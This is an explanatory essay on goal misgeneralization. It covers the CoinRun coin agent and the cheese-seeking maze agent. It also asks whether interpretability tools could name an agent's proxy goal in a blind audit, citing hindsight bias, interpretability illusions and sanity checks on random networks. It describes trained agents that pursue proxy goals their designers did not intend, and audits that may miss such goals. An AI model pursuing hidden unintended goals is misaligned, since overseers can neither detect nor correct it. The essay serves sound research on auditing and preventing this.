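# Hindsight in Tracing Proxy Goals, and Blind Tests of Whether Interpretability Can Name Them

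## Proxy goals and how researchers trace them inside a network

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Researchers first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The designers choose the reward to express an intended goal, such as collecting a coin in a video game. The agent can instead end up pursuing a proxy goal, which coincided with the intended goal throughout training, such as reaching the spot where the coin always lay. The failure shows only when a distribution shift, a difference between the training situations and later ones, means that the two goals no longer coincide.

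Goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They also tried replacing the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed that partner capably around the map while its score fell further and further below zero. Only following the bad partner counts as goal misgeneralization, and it earned the agent far less reward than standing still would have.

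### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. Software generates each level from a seed number. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

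In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version of the game in which the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In the 2022 conference version, Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across ten random seeds, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the result.

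An agent that ignores a randomly placed coin will still often collect it, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how many coins an agent picks up in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's better avoidance of lava and monsters could plausibly account for the gap. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would. The case for a proxy goal in CoinRun therefore rests on how closely the agent behaves like one that can't see the coin, not on the number of missed coins alone.

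Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but not which goal it had learned instead. Running to the end of the level fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues separated these by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which favours "move right". The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that picks actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so the two outputs had learned different proxies. The researchers needed another altered level to find this out, and they could design it because they already had both hypotheses in mind.

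### Why the training levels cannot settle it

Shah and colleagues describe the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training reaches depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the learning method to produce some solutions rather than others.

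Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ the reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. They call a level non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

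that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. On such a level nothing in the reward can ever count against pursuing the proxy as well as possible. CoinRun with the coin always at the end consists, near enough, of nothing but such levels, and a million more of them wouldn't help.

A few distinguishing levels may not help either. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below that of the best policy. Real training ends with a policy whose average reward is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with the proxy-pursuing policy.

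This result shows what is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model how likely it is. Results from CoinRun are more encouraging. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues have an example that points the other way. In a small grid world, their agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields that gave no reward in themselves. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Apples had earned reward in training and shields never had, so the agent had the information that separates the two goals, but this evidently wasn't enough.

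An observer who watches the agent only on training levels can't tell the two goals apart, and neither can the training process, because both goals produce the same runs. To learn more, the observer has to change the environment or look inside the network. Finding a useful change to the environment requires either a guess about the proxy or some kind of search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a search in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and the agent trains on those. They prove that an idealised version rules out goal misgeneralization, and find that current versions reduce it without always removing it. Their method needs no prior idea of the proxy, but it does need a reliable reward on the unusual levels the adversary finds. It produces a better agent without identifying the goal the old one was pursuing. *Understanding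 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works without looking inside the network. It tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones, using a few hidden variables modelled on theories of associative learning in psychology.

### What researchers do inside a network

An activation is the number that one unit in a network produces for a particular input. Activations change with every frame of the game, even after training ends and the network's weights are fixed.

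Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A high value means that the filter responded at the matching place in the image, so a channel can work as a map of where something is. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent whose proxy goal they knew beforehand. The layer they worked on had 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations per frame.

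A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, such as whether a coin is on the screen. They must first label a set of inputs as coin or no coin. If a linear probe succeeds, the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that studies the mechanisms inside networks, points out that a probe can only find concepts researchers are already looking for. It adds that a probe's success shows only a correlation, because the network may carry the information without using it.

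Activation resampling, also known as patching, tests whether a network uses the information that its activations appear to carry. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, a channel in a game-playing agent may seem to encode the coin's position. If it does, and if the agent's choices depend on it, then copying in values from another level with the coin in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour. Values from a level with the coin elsewhere should make the agent act as if the coin were there.

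The choice of inputs limits what patching can reveal. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with a language model given two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. Patching between them identifies the parts of the model that make the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". It reveals nothing about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

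A steering vector also starts from a pair. The researcher records the activations $a$ on two inputs that differ in one respect and subtracts:

$$v = a(\text{level with coin}) - a(\text{same level without coin}).$$

On later runs, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. If subtracting $v$ makes an agent behave as if there were no coin, $v$ captures something that the agent's coin-seeking depends on.

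Each of these tools requires a researcher to supply the concept, either as labels for the probe or as a well-chosen pair for the others. A researcher can build a pair to test whether "right-hand end" matters, but has no particular reason to do so without first thinking of that concept.

### Tracing a goal and identifying one

To trace a proxy goal, researchers start with a goal that somebody has already named and look for the parts of the network that represent or drive it. Identifying a proxy goal means working out what the goal is from the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues make almost the same distinction across their whole field, writing that concept-based work "identifies network components for given roles", while reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components". Identifying a proxy goal takes a bit more than reverse engineering, because researchers who know the parts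 and their roles must still infer what the agent pursues.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Some methods, most notably sparse autoencoders, break activations into pieces without anyone specifying what to look for, but a person or another model then has to say what each piece means. They usually do this by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the interpreter's prior beliefs shape the reading. Circuit discovery, a popular technique for isolating the part of a network that performs some task, begins with a human choosing the task.

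There is also a formula for inferring a goal from behaviour alone, and it has the same dependence built in. In the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give, the probability of a goal $R$ after watching a run $\tau$ is

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

the likelihood of the run given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. A goal that nobody put in the prior cannot come out on top. In their small grid world the candidates were simply all the squares that the agent could reach. For anything larger, they concede, a useful prior is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

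The network may also contain no compact representation of a proxy goal. The definition that Shah and colleagues use concerns behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal at all. A network could plausibly have a channel that tracks cheese, but it's less obvious what "move right" would look like internally. It could be little more than a bias towards one button, spread over many layers. An auditor with excellent tools might then describe every part correctly and still struggle to call any of it a goal.

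*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is close to an accidental blind test, because it analyzed a CoinRun agent before anyone had reported the failure. The researchers used attribution, a calculation of how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output, and grouped the channels into a handful of features that they labelled by hand, including "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "long left-facing wall". The work was careful, and parts of it passed a hard check. After the researchers edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The failures they studied were deaths on ordinary levels, about 1 in 200, such as a collision with a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden from view.

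Other researchers later ran the same published model with the coin moved, and the agent went right past it. Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature and a wall feature, and could see that both fed into the agent's estimate of success. But the coin was at the end of every level, so nothing in those levels showed which of the two the agent was heading for. They weren't looking for a proxy goal, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed identification. Still, the case makes it hard to assume that good internal analysis would have revealed the proxy along the way.

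A blind test can check whether interpretability can name a proxy goal in advance. An auditor (a person, a team or an AI agent) receives a trained agent, its training environment and a description of the intended goal. A sealed answer key records the proxy goal and the distribution shift that exposes it. The auditors then write down what they think the agent pursues. They might repeat the intended goal, name the wrong proxy, or report a proxy in an agent that has none. They might also get the right answer just by watching the agent play some unusual levels, in which case the result would not show that the interpretability tools helped.

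## What knowing the answer contributes to a tracing result

Researchers who trace a proxy goal already know what the goal is when they start examining the network. Psychologists have documented several ways that knowing a result can distort research, and some of them probably affect interpretability too. But knowing the goal also shows researchers where to look, even if they are perfectly honest and unbiased.

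### Hindsight bias, HARKing and undisclosed choices

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were misinformed. Across six versions of the experiment, students told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher average probability than students who read only the account. This held for all 24 reported outcomes, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

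The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An interpretability researcher makes a similar judgment when deciding which of 128 channels to examine further.

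In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. A research team's sincere belief that it would have spotted the proxy without knowing the answer is therefore weak evidence. The replication record is mixed, so it is less certain how weak. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated this second experiment with 890 participants.

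HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is a fault in reporting. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as if it had come first. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. Bosco (2015) reports signs that it threatens findings in personnel psychology, while *The Costs of HARKing* argues that many of its supposed harms lack evidence or come from other practices. Researchers who state at the start of a tracing paper which failure they set out to explain are not HARKing.

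Undisclosed analytic choice means trying several reasonable analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a single standard test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They then allowed four common freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures, adding a few participants after a first look at the results, adjusting for gender or not, and dropping one of three conditions or keeping all three. With all four, 60.7% of the simulated experiments produced at least one significant result. They also used such freedoms in a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and got the false result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

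These problems can occur separately. A team with strong hindsight bias may report every analysis it ran, and a team can try twenty analyses to support a hypothesis it held from the start. Full disclosure fixes HARKing and undisclosed choice, but it can't show how the team would have done without knowing the answer.

### Where the answer gets in

Knowing the proxy goal in advance can influence almost every decision in an interpretability study. The table uses a CoinRun agent to compare a researcher who knows that the agent runs past a moved coin with one who knows only the game and the intended goal.

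| Decision | Researcher who knows the proxy | Researcher who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Picks an agent that has already failed | May be studying an agent with no proxy goal |
| Inputs to contrast | Compares levels that differ only in where the coin lies | Has dozens of possible differences to try |
| Layer and units | Looks for units that respond to the coin or to the right-hand end | Has to work out what each unit does |
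| Measure of success | Checks whether an edit makes the agent go for the coin | Has no particular change in behaviour to aim for |
| What to report | Reports the units that bear on the failure | Has a long list of features and no obvious way to rank them |

Knowing the answer probably helps most in choosing inputs. A researcher who moves the coin and holds everything else fixed has isolated the relevant variable before any patching or steering begins. Knowing the answer also affects how success is measured, though less visibly. A researcher can try an edit at several layers and strengths and keep the setting that produces the expected behaviour, but only if they already expect a particular behaviour. And when researchers study only agents that have failed, they can't learn how often the same procedure would "find" a proxy in an agent without one.

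*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, offers a more formal version of this list. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers select by fixing the questions they put to the network, the class of explanations they will consider, and the measure of error. A researcher can choose these so that a favoured explanation is selected. The paper recommends reporting these choices so that readers can recognize a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding.

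### Counting the comparisons

A made-up example shows how much work one named target saves. Suppose a layer has 128 channels, like the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, and a researcher scores how well each channel's map matches the position of some object. Suppose also that 1% of channel–object pairs match well by accident. The expected number of false leads is

$$\text{channels} \times \text{candidate targets} \times \text{accidental match rate}.$$

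With one named target, there are 128 comparisons and about 1 false lead. With 50 candidate targets, there are 6,400 comparisons and about 64 false leads. If one channel does track the object that matters, the researcher who knows the target has about two leads to follow up, one of which is right, while a researcher who doesn't know the target has about 65.

Chance matches are fairly easy to remove. The researcher can score the surviving pairs again on fresh levels, and if accidents on the two sets of levels are independent, the 64 false leads shrink to fewer than one. Real but irrelevant matches are much harder to remove. For example, the buzzsaw feature that Hilton and colleagues found would show up again on fresh levels and pass causal tests, since the agent does use it, but avoiding buzzsaws is not a proxy goal. A researcher who knows the proxy can set such features aside at once, while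 a blind auditor has to establish which of the many features the agent uses reflects what it is pursuing.

The list of 50 may also leave out the right answer. If the proxy is a combination, such as a coin next to a wall, the researcher has to consider pairs. Fifty objects make 1,225 pairs, or 156,800 comparisons with the 128 channels. A proxy such as "move right" is not an object, so no list of objects would include it.

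*Dead Salmons* points out that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the risk of settling on a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses. A researcher who tests a single named target therefore has a stronger claim about the channel that matches it. But testing only that target also makes the result weaker evidence that anyone could have found it without knowing it beforehand.

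### The argument, premise by premise

1. The researchers knew the proxy goal, and the shift that exposes it, before they opened the network.
2. They used this knowledge at the steps that decided the result, such as the choice of inputs to compare.
3. Nothing in the study shows that the method could have supplied the same knowledge.
4. A result supports the claim that a method would have found something only if the result would have been less likely with a method that couldn't.

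It follows that the tracing result gives little or no reason to think that the method would have found the proxy unaided.

The fourth premise is a point about evidence, and a formula shows why the conclusion says "little or no" and not simply "no". Let $F$ be the claim that the method would have found the proxy unaided, and $T$ the event that tracing succeeded with the answer in hand. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid T)}{P(\neg F\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid F)}{P(T\mid \neg F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}.$$

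Suppose that tracing succeeds 90% of the time with a method that can discover proxies unaided and 60% of the time with one that can't. A success then multiplies the odds that the method is capable by only 1.5, which raises a 50% probability to 60%. A failure is more informative and lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, because a method that can't locate a proxy somebody has already named is unlikely to name one itself. Now suppose that a capable method succeeds in half of all blind tests and an incapable one succeeds by luck in 5%. A single blind success would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. These figures are invented, but a blind success is stronger evidence than a tracing success as long as knowing the answer makes tracing fairly easy for both kinds of method.

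The second premise is the most open to dispute, and it holds in some studies but not others. A researcher might look through every channel in a layer and notice a striking map that nobody had asked for. That would be a discovery of sorts, although Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that knowing an outcome also affects what people notice. The argument also allows that looking inside a network can produce new ideas. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) that used Fourier transforms to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, but they knew exactly which task the network performed. An auditor of an agent with an unknown goal could not count on knowing that.

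### Does a causal test escape the argument?

One objection is that where a hypothesis came from doesn't affect whether it is true. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people test it. If a researcher changes one channel and the agent heads somewhere else, the channel influences the agent, whether the researcher thought of that channel because of a known failure or by luck. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. If the objection is right, a known answer helps only with the description, and the intervention validates it independently.

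The objection holds when the question is whether a part is used. For example, the buzzsaw edit by Hilton and colleagues would be just as convincing no matter how they came to suspect those weights.

Whether the method could have found the proxy is a different question, and the answer depends on where the idea came from. Scientists can usually ignore an idea's origin because they are testing the idea itself, but here they are testing whether the method can produce it. Suppose two teams change the same channel in the same agent and see the same change in behaviour. The first team was told the proxy, and the second worked it out from the network. Both have equally good evidence that the channel steers the agent, but only the second has shown that its method can detect an unknown proxy.

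### Interpretability illusions and random networks

A causal test can mislead even about what a network uses. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect what the network computes. In work by Makelov and colleagues (2023), cited in *Dead Salmons*, patching a subspace (a chosen set of directions in activation space) produced such an illusion by activating an alternative pathway.

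The problem is worse when researchers fit the intervention to their hypothesis. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that the network might implement and fit a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then swap mapped values between runs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. They also reached 100% accuracy on this measure using language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task, which was to work out which person in a sentence receives something.

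The theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only linear maps, and swapping one channel's raw values requires no fitted map. Simple interventions on game-playing agents therefore provide stronger evidence. But the more freedom researchers have to fit a map to an answer they already know, the less a successful swap proves. *Dead Salmons* adds that when one explanation scores high, an incompatible explanation may score just as high. Researchers can use a swap test to evaluate their own hypothesis, but the test doesn't show whether that hypothesis is better than others.

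The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis reported regions that responded to emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Other findings passed the check. For example, probes for the location of places clearly did better on the final layers of a trained model than on those of randomized ones.

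Methods that need no hypothesis have similar trouble. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted which words activate it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones. Descriptions of the random models' features could still be accurate, because those features tended to respond to one or a few specific words and were therefore easy to describe. In trained models, the features became less tied to single words in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this.

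In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomized autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on the precision of causal edits (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features of varying frequency. All four autoencoder designs they tested reconstructed these activations fairly well, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

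If real networks behave like this artificial one, a proxy that depends on something rare in training could easily be missing from the list of features. A researcher who already knows the proxy can search the list for it, notice that it is absent and train a probe instead, but an auditor who relies on the list for ideas would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

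## The maze-solving agent, analysed after its failure was known

Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint representations of a goal inside a trained game-playing network. Their agent moves a mouse through a maze to find a piece of cheese, but it sometimes heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese lay in training. They described the work in a long online write-up in March 2023 and in a paper that October. The paper is tidier, but the write-up records the order in which things happened, including hunches and dead ends, so readers can check what the researchers already knew at each step of the analysis.

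### A network chosen for its failure

The two rival goals had been described before anyone trained the network. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a navigation task with a location as the proxy might induce goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues then built such a task and trained 15 maze-solving networks. For network $n$, they placed the cheese at random within the top-right $n \times n$ squares. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode.

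Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. They chose it because it misgeneralizes, is large enough to be hard to understand, and behaves in ways that are easy to watch. So before their first measurement they knew that the network had a fault, that moving the cheese would expose it, and that the corner was the likely proxy.

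The corner is a messier proxy than the end of a CoinRun level. A comment under the write-up by Mini and colleagues points out that going to the top-right region did not maximize reward for network 5, because a mouse that stopped there could still be several squares from the cheese. The two goals coincided exactly only for network 1, whose cheese was always in the corner square, and that network learned to go there. When the cheese is elsewhere, network 5 sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and in some mazes to neither, so describing it as pursuing the corner would be at best half correct.

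### Decision squares and the regression

The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The researchers defined a decision square as the place where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate. They needed to know both candidate goals to write this definition. An auditor who had never thought of the corner could not mark a decision square, and would not know that some mazes can't be used to tell the two goals apart because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

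Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region used in training, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese, its intended goal, in 71.4% of these, even though it is a standard example of goal misgeneralization.

They next tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Three features went into the main model:

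- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Larger values of each made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a bit more than a third fewer errors. The researchers concluded that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances and does not pick between them at random.

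The candidate features also came from the two named goals. The team began with eleven. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square and two versions of the corner), and the eleventh was a measure of the cheese's coordinates. A regression on these features can show how the balance between cheese and corner shifts from maze to maze, but it can't reveal a third destination.

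The evidence for the three features is also uneven. Accuracy falls to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner, but stays just below 82% if either of the others is removed. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting feature, because an agent that planned efficiently would choose based only on the number of steps. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for this effect before the work began, so it counts as an advance prediction. But Mini and colleagues reported in the comments under their write-up that this feature predicted nothing in some regressions on a second batch of mazes. The paper describes its conclusions as holding on a second batch, which seems slightly overstated for this feature.

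Knowing the two goals also misled the team for a while. In some mazes the mouse goes to a dead end well short of the corner and stays there. The researchers admit that they "wrote off deviations" as exceptions because they expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal. They corrected this only shortly before publishing. They still thought the agent had some kind of top-right goal, but no longer thought its goals were just some combination of cheese and corner.

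### How the team found eleven cheese channels

The paper presents the channels before the steering vectors, but the write-up shows that the team worked in the opposite order. Turner's first idea was to build a steering vector, which the team called the cheese vector, from a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted it on later steps, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

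Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. He noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese and had no other effect that he could see. The team had built a maze editor that updated a display of the activations as they moved the cheese. They went through all 128 channels in that layer and, without using a numerical threshold, picked out eleven that visibly followed the cheese, including channel 55.

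This step relied less on hindsight than the others. A blind auditor who was told the intended goal would know that cheese matters, so they could have built the same pair of mazes and might well have found the same channels. But all eleven channels track the intended goal. The team did not identify any channel that tracks the top-right corner in this way, although the corner is what makes the network a case of goal misgeneralization.

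A reader commenting on the write-up also questioned whether the channels represent a goal at all, asking why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode where the cheese is. An agent that avoided cheese would need the same map. Turner replied that any motivation has to reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation, and that changing where the agent registers the cheese is one way of redirecting its cheese-seeking. Grietzer added that different cheese channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, they are a little more than copies of one map, but the team said it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of them.

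### Resampling and retargeting

In the first causal test, resampling, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven channels with values from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the two mazes had the cheese in different places, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero. The researchers accept that the channels also weakly affect behaviour in other ways.

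They added a control with eleven randomly chosen channels from the same layer. Here they measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square, in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of the disturbance remained even when the cheese was in the same place, which was more than the random channels caused in either condition. The team called the result somewhat weaker than expected and suggested that they might have selected channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. That's plausible, and it's a typical risk when people inspect the parts before choosing which to test.

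In the second test, the researchers tried to send the mouse to squares they chose. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to the target square, and the mouse often went towards that square. They had chosen +5.5 by hand on one maze, so they already knew what behaviour they were trying to produce.

To measure success, they took the direct path from the start to the target and computed

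$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network takes the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. The result is a kind of average probability per step, which makes short and long paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, each at a strength of +1.0.

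At a probability of 0.647 per step, the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move. At 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The mouse can make a wrong move and still arrive, so its real success rate is higher, but the edits clearly don't give full control. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did, and Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking machinery they did not find.

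Retargeting also worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the write-up, Turner estimated off the cuff that it succeeded 50% of the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% for the bottom right. So the team's edits to the cheese channels changed where the mouse looked for cheese, but left the proxy, its pull towards the top right, more or less intact.

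### The vector for the corner

The team eventually found a way to influence corner-seeking after several attempts, which Turner describes in a follow-up post. In January 2023 he had failed to find any useful vector besides the one for cheese, and a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, had searched specifically for a top-right vector. Grietzer then noticed that the mouse was more inclined to go to the top right when the maze had an open path reaching closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze, added a corridor leading to the extreme top right, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. This worked on the first attempt, which he had given a 30% chance of success.

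An auditor who didn't already suspect that the top right mattered would have had no obvious reason to compare those two mazes. There are many ways to add a corridor to a maze, and the researchers chose this one because they had the corner in mind and had watched how the mouse behaved near it. They needed to know the proxy to construct the top-right vector, unlike the cheese vector, which they could construct knowing only the intended goal.

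Each vector worked in only one direction. The team tested them on 100 mazes, measuring how likely the agent was, at the decision square, to take the first step towards the cheese or towards the corner.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

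Grietzer proposed a fairly natural explanation for the cheese result. Subtracting the vector seems to stop the network from registering cheese at a particular place, and adding it does nothing because the network already registers the cheese there. Several checks support this. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse behave incoherently rather than just ignore the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, though in a few mazes it didn't.

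The top-right result is harder to explain. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector should then lower it, but it didn't, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

The vector may instead mostly encode the presence of an open path at a certain place. Adding it would then attract the mouse to that place, and subtracting it in a maze without such a path would do nothing, because there would be nothing to remove. This is also consistent with another of Turner's observations: when he took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the centre. Small mazes sit in the middle of the grid with solid wall around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze is near the centre of a large one. This is a conjecture, and the vector from one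 large maze did transfer to some others, but the vector seems tied to a position in the image at least as much as to the idea of a corner.

Tracing the proxy would require something like the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun, removing the relevant part of the network so that the mouse stops favouring the corner. The team could strengthen corner-seeking but not switch it off. Even with the proxy named in advance, an environment that was easy to study and full access to the network, they located much more of the intended goal than of the proxy. This is a reason to expect that a blind auditor would struggle to find the proxy, though another team with other tools might have done better.

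### What outsiders predicted from the training description

The researchers knew about hindsight bias and took steps against it. In March 2023, shortly before the write-up appeared, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to record their expectations in public. The team favoured shard theory, the view that a trained agent has several influences on its decisions and that different situations activate different ones. Team members had also recorded predictions during the project, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

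The questionnaire described the architecture, the reward, the range of maze sizes, and the 5-by-5 region where the cheese had been. It also disclosed most of what a blind test would hide. The introduction called the network one of the "goal misgeneralization agents". The first question asked how the policy would behave when the cheese was outside that region, which gave away the distribution shift. Another defined decision squares as places where the agent chooses between the cheese and the top right. A third asked how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined a sub-policy pursuing cheese with one pursuing the top-right corner.

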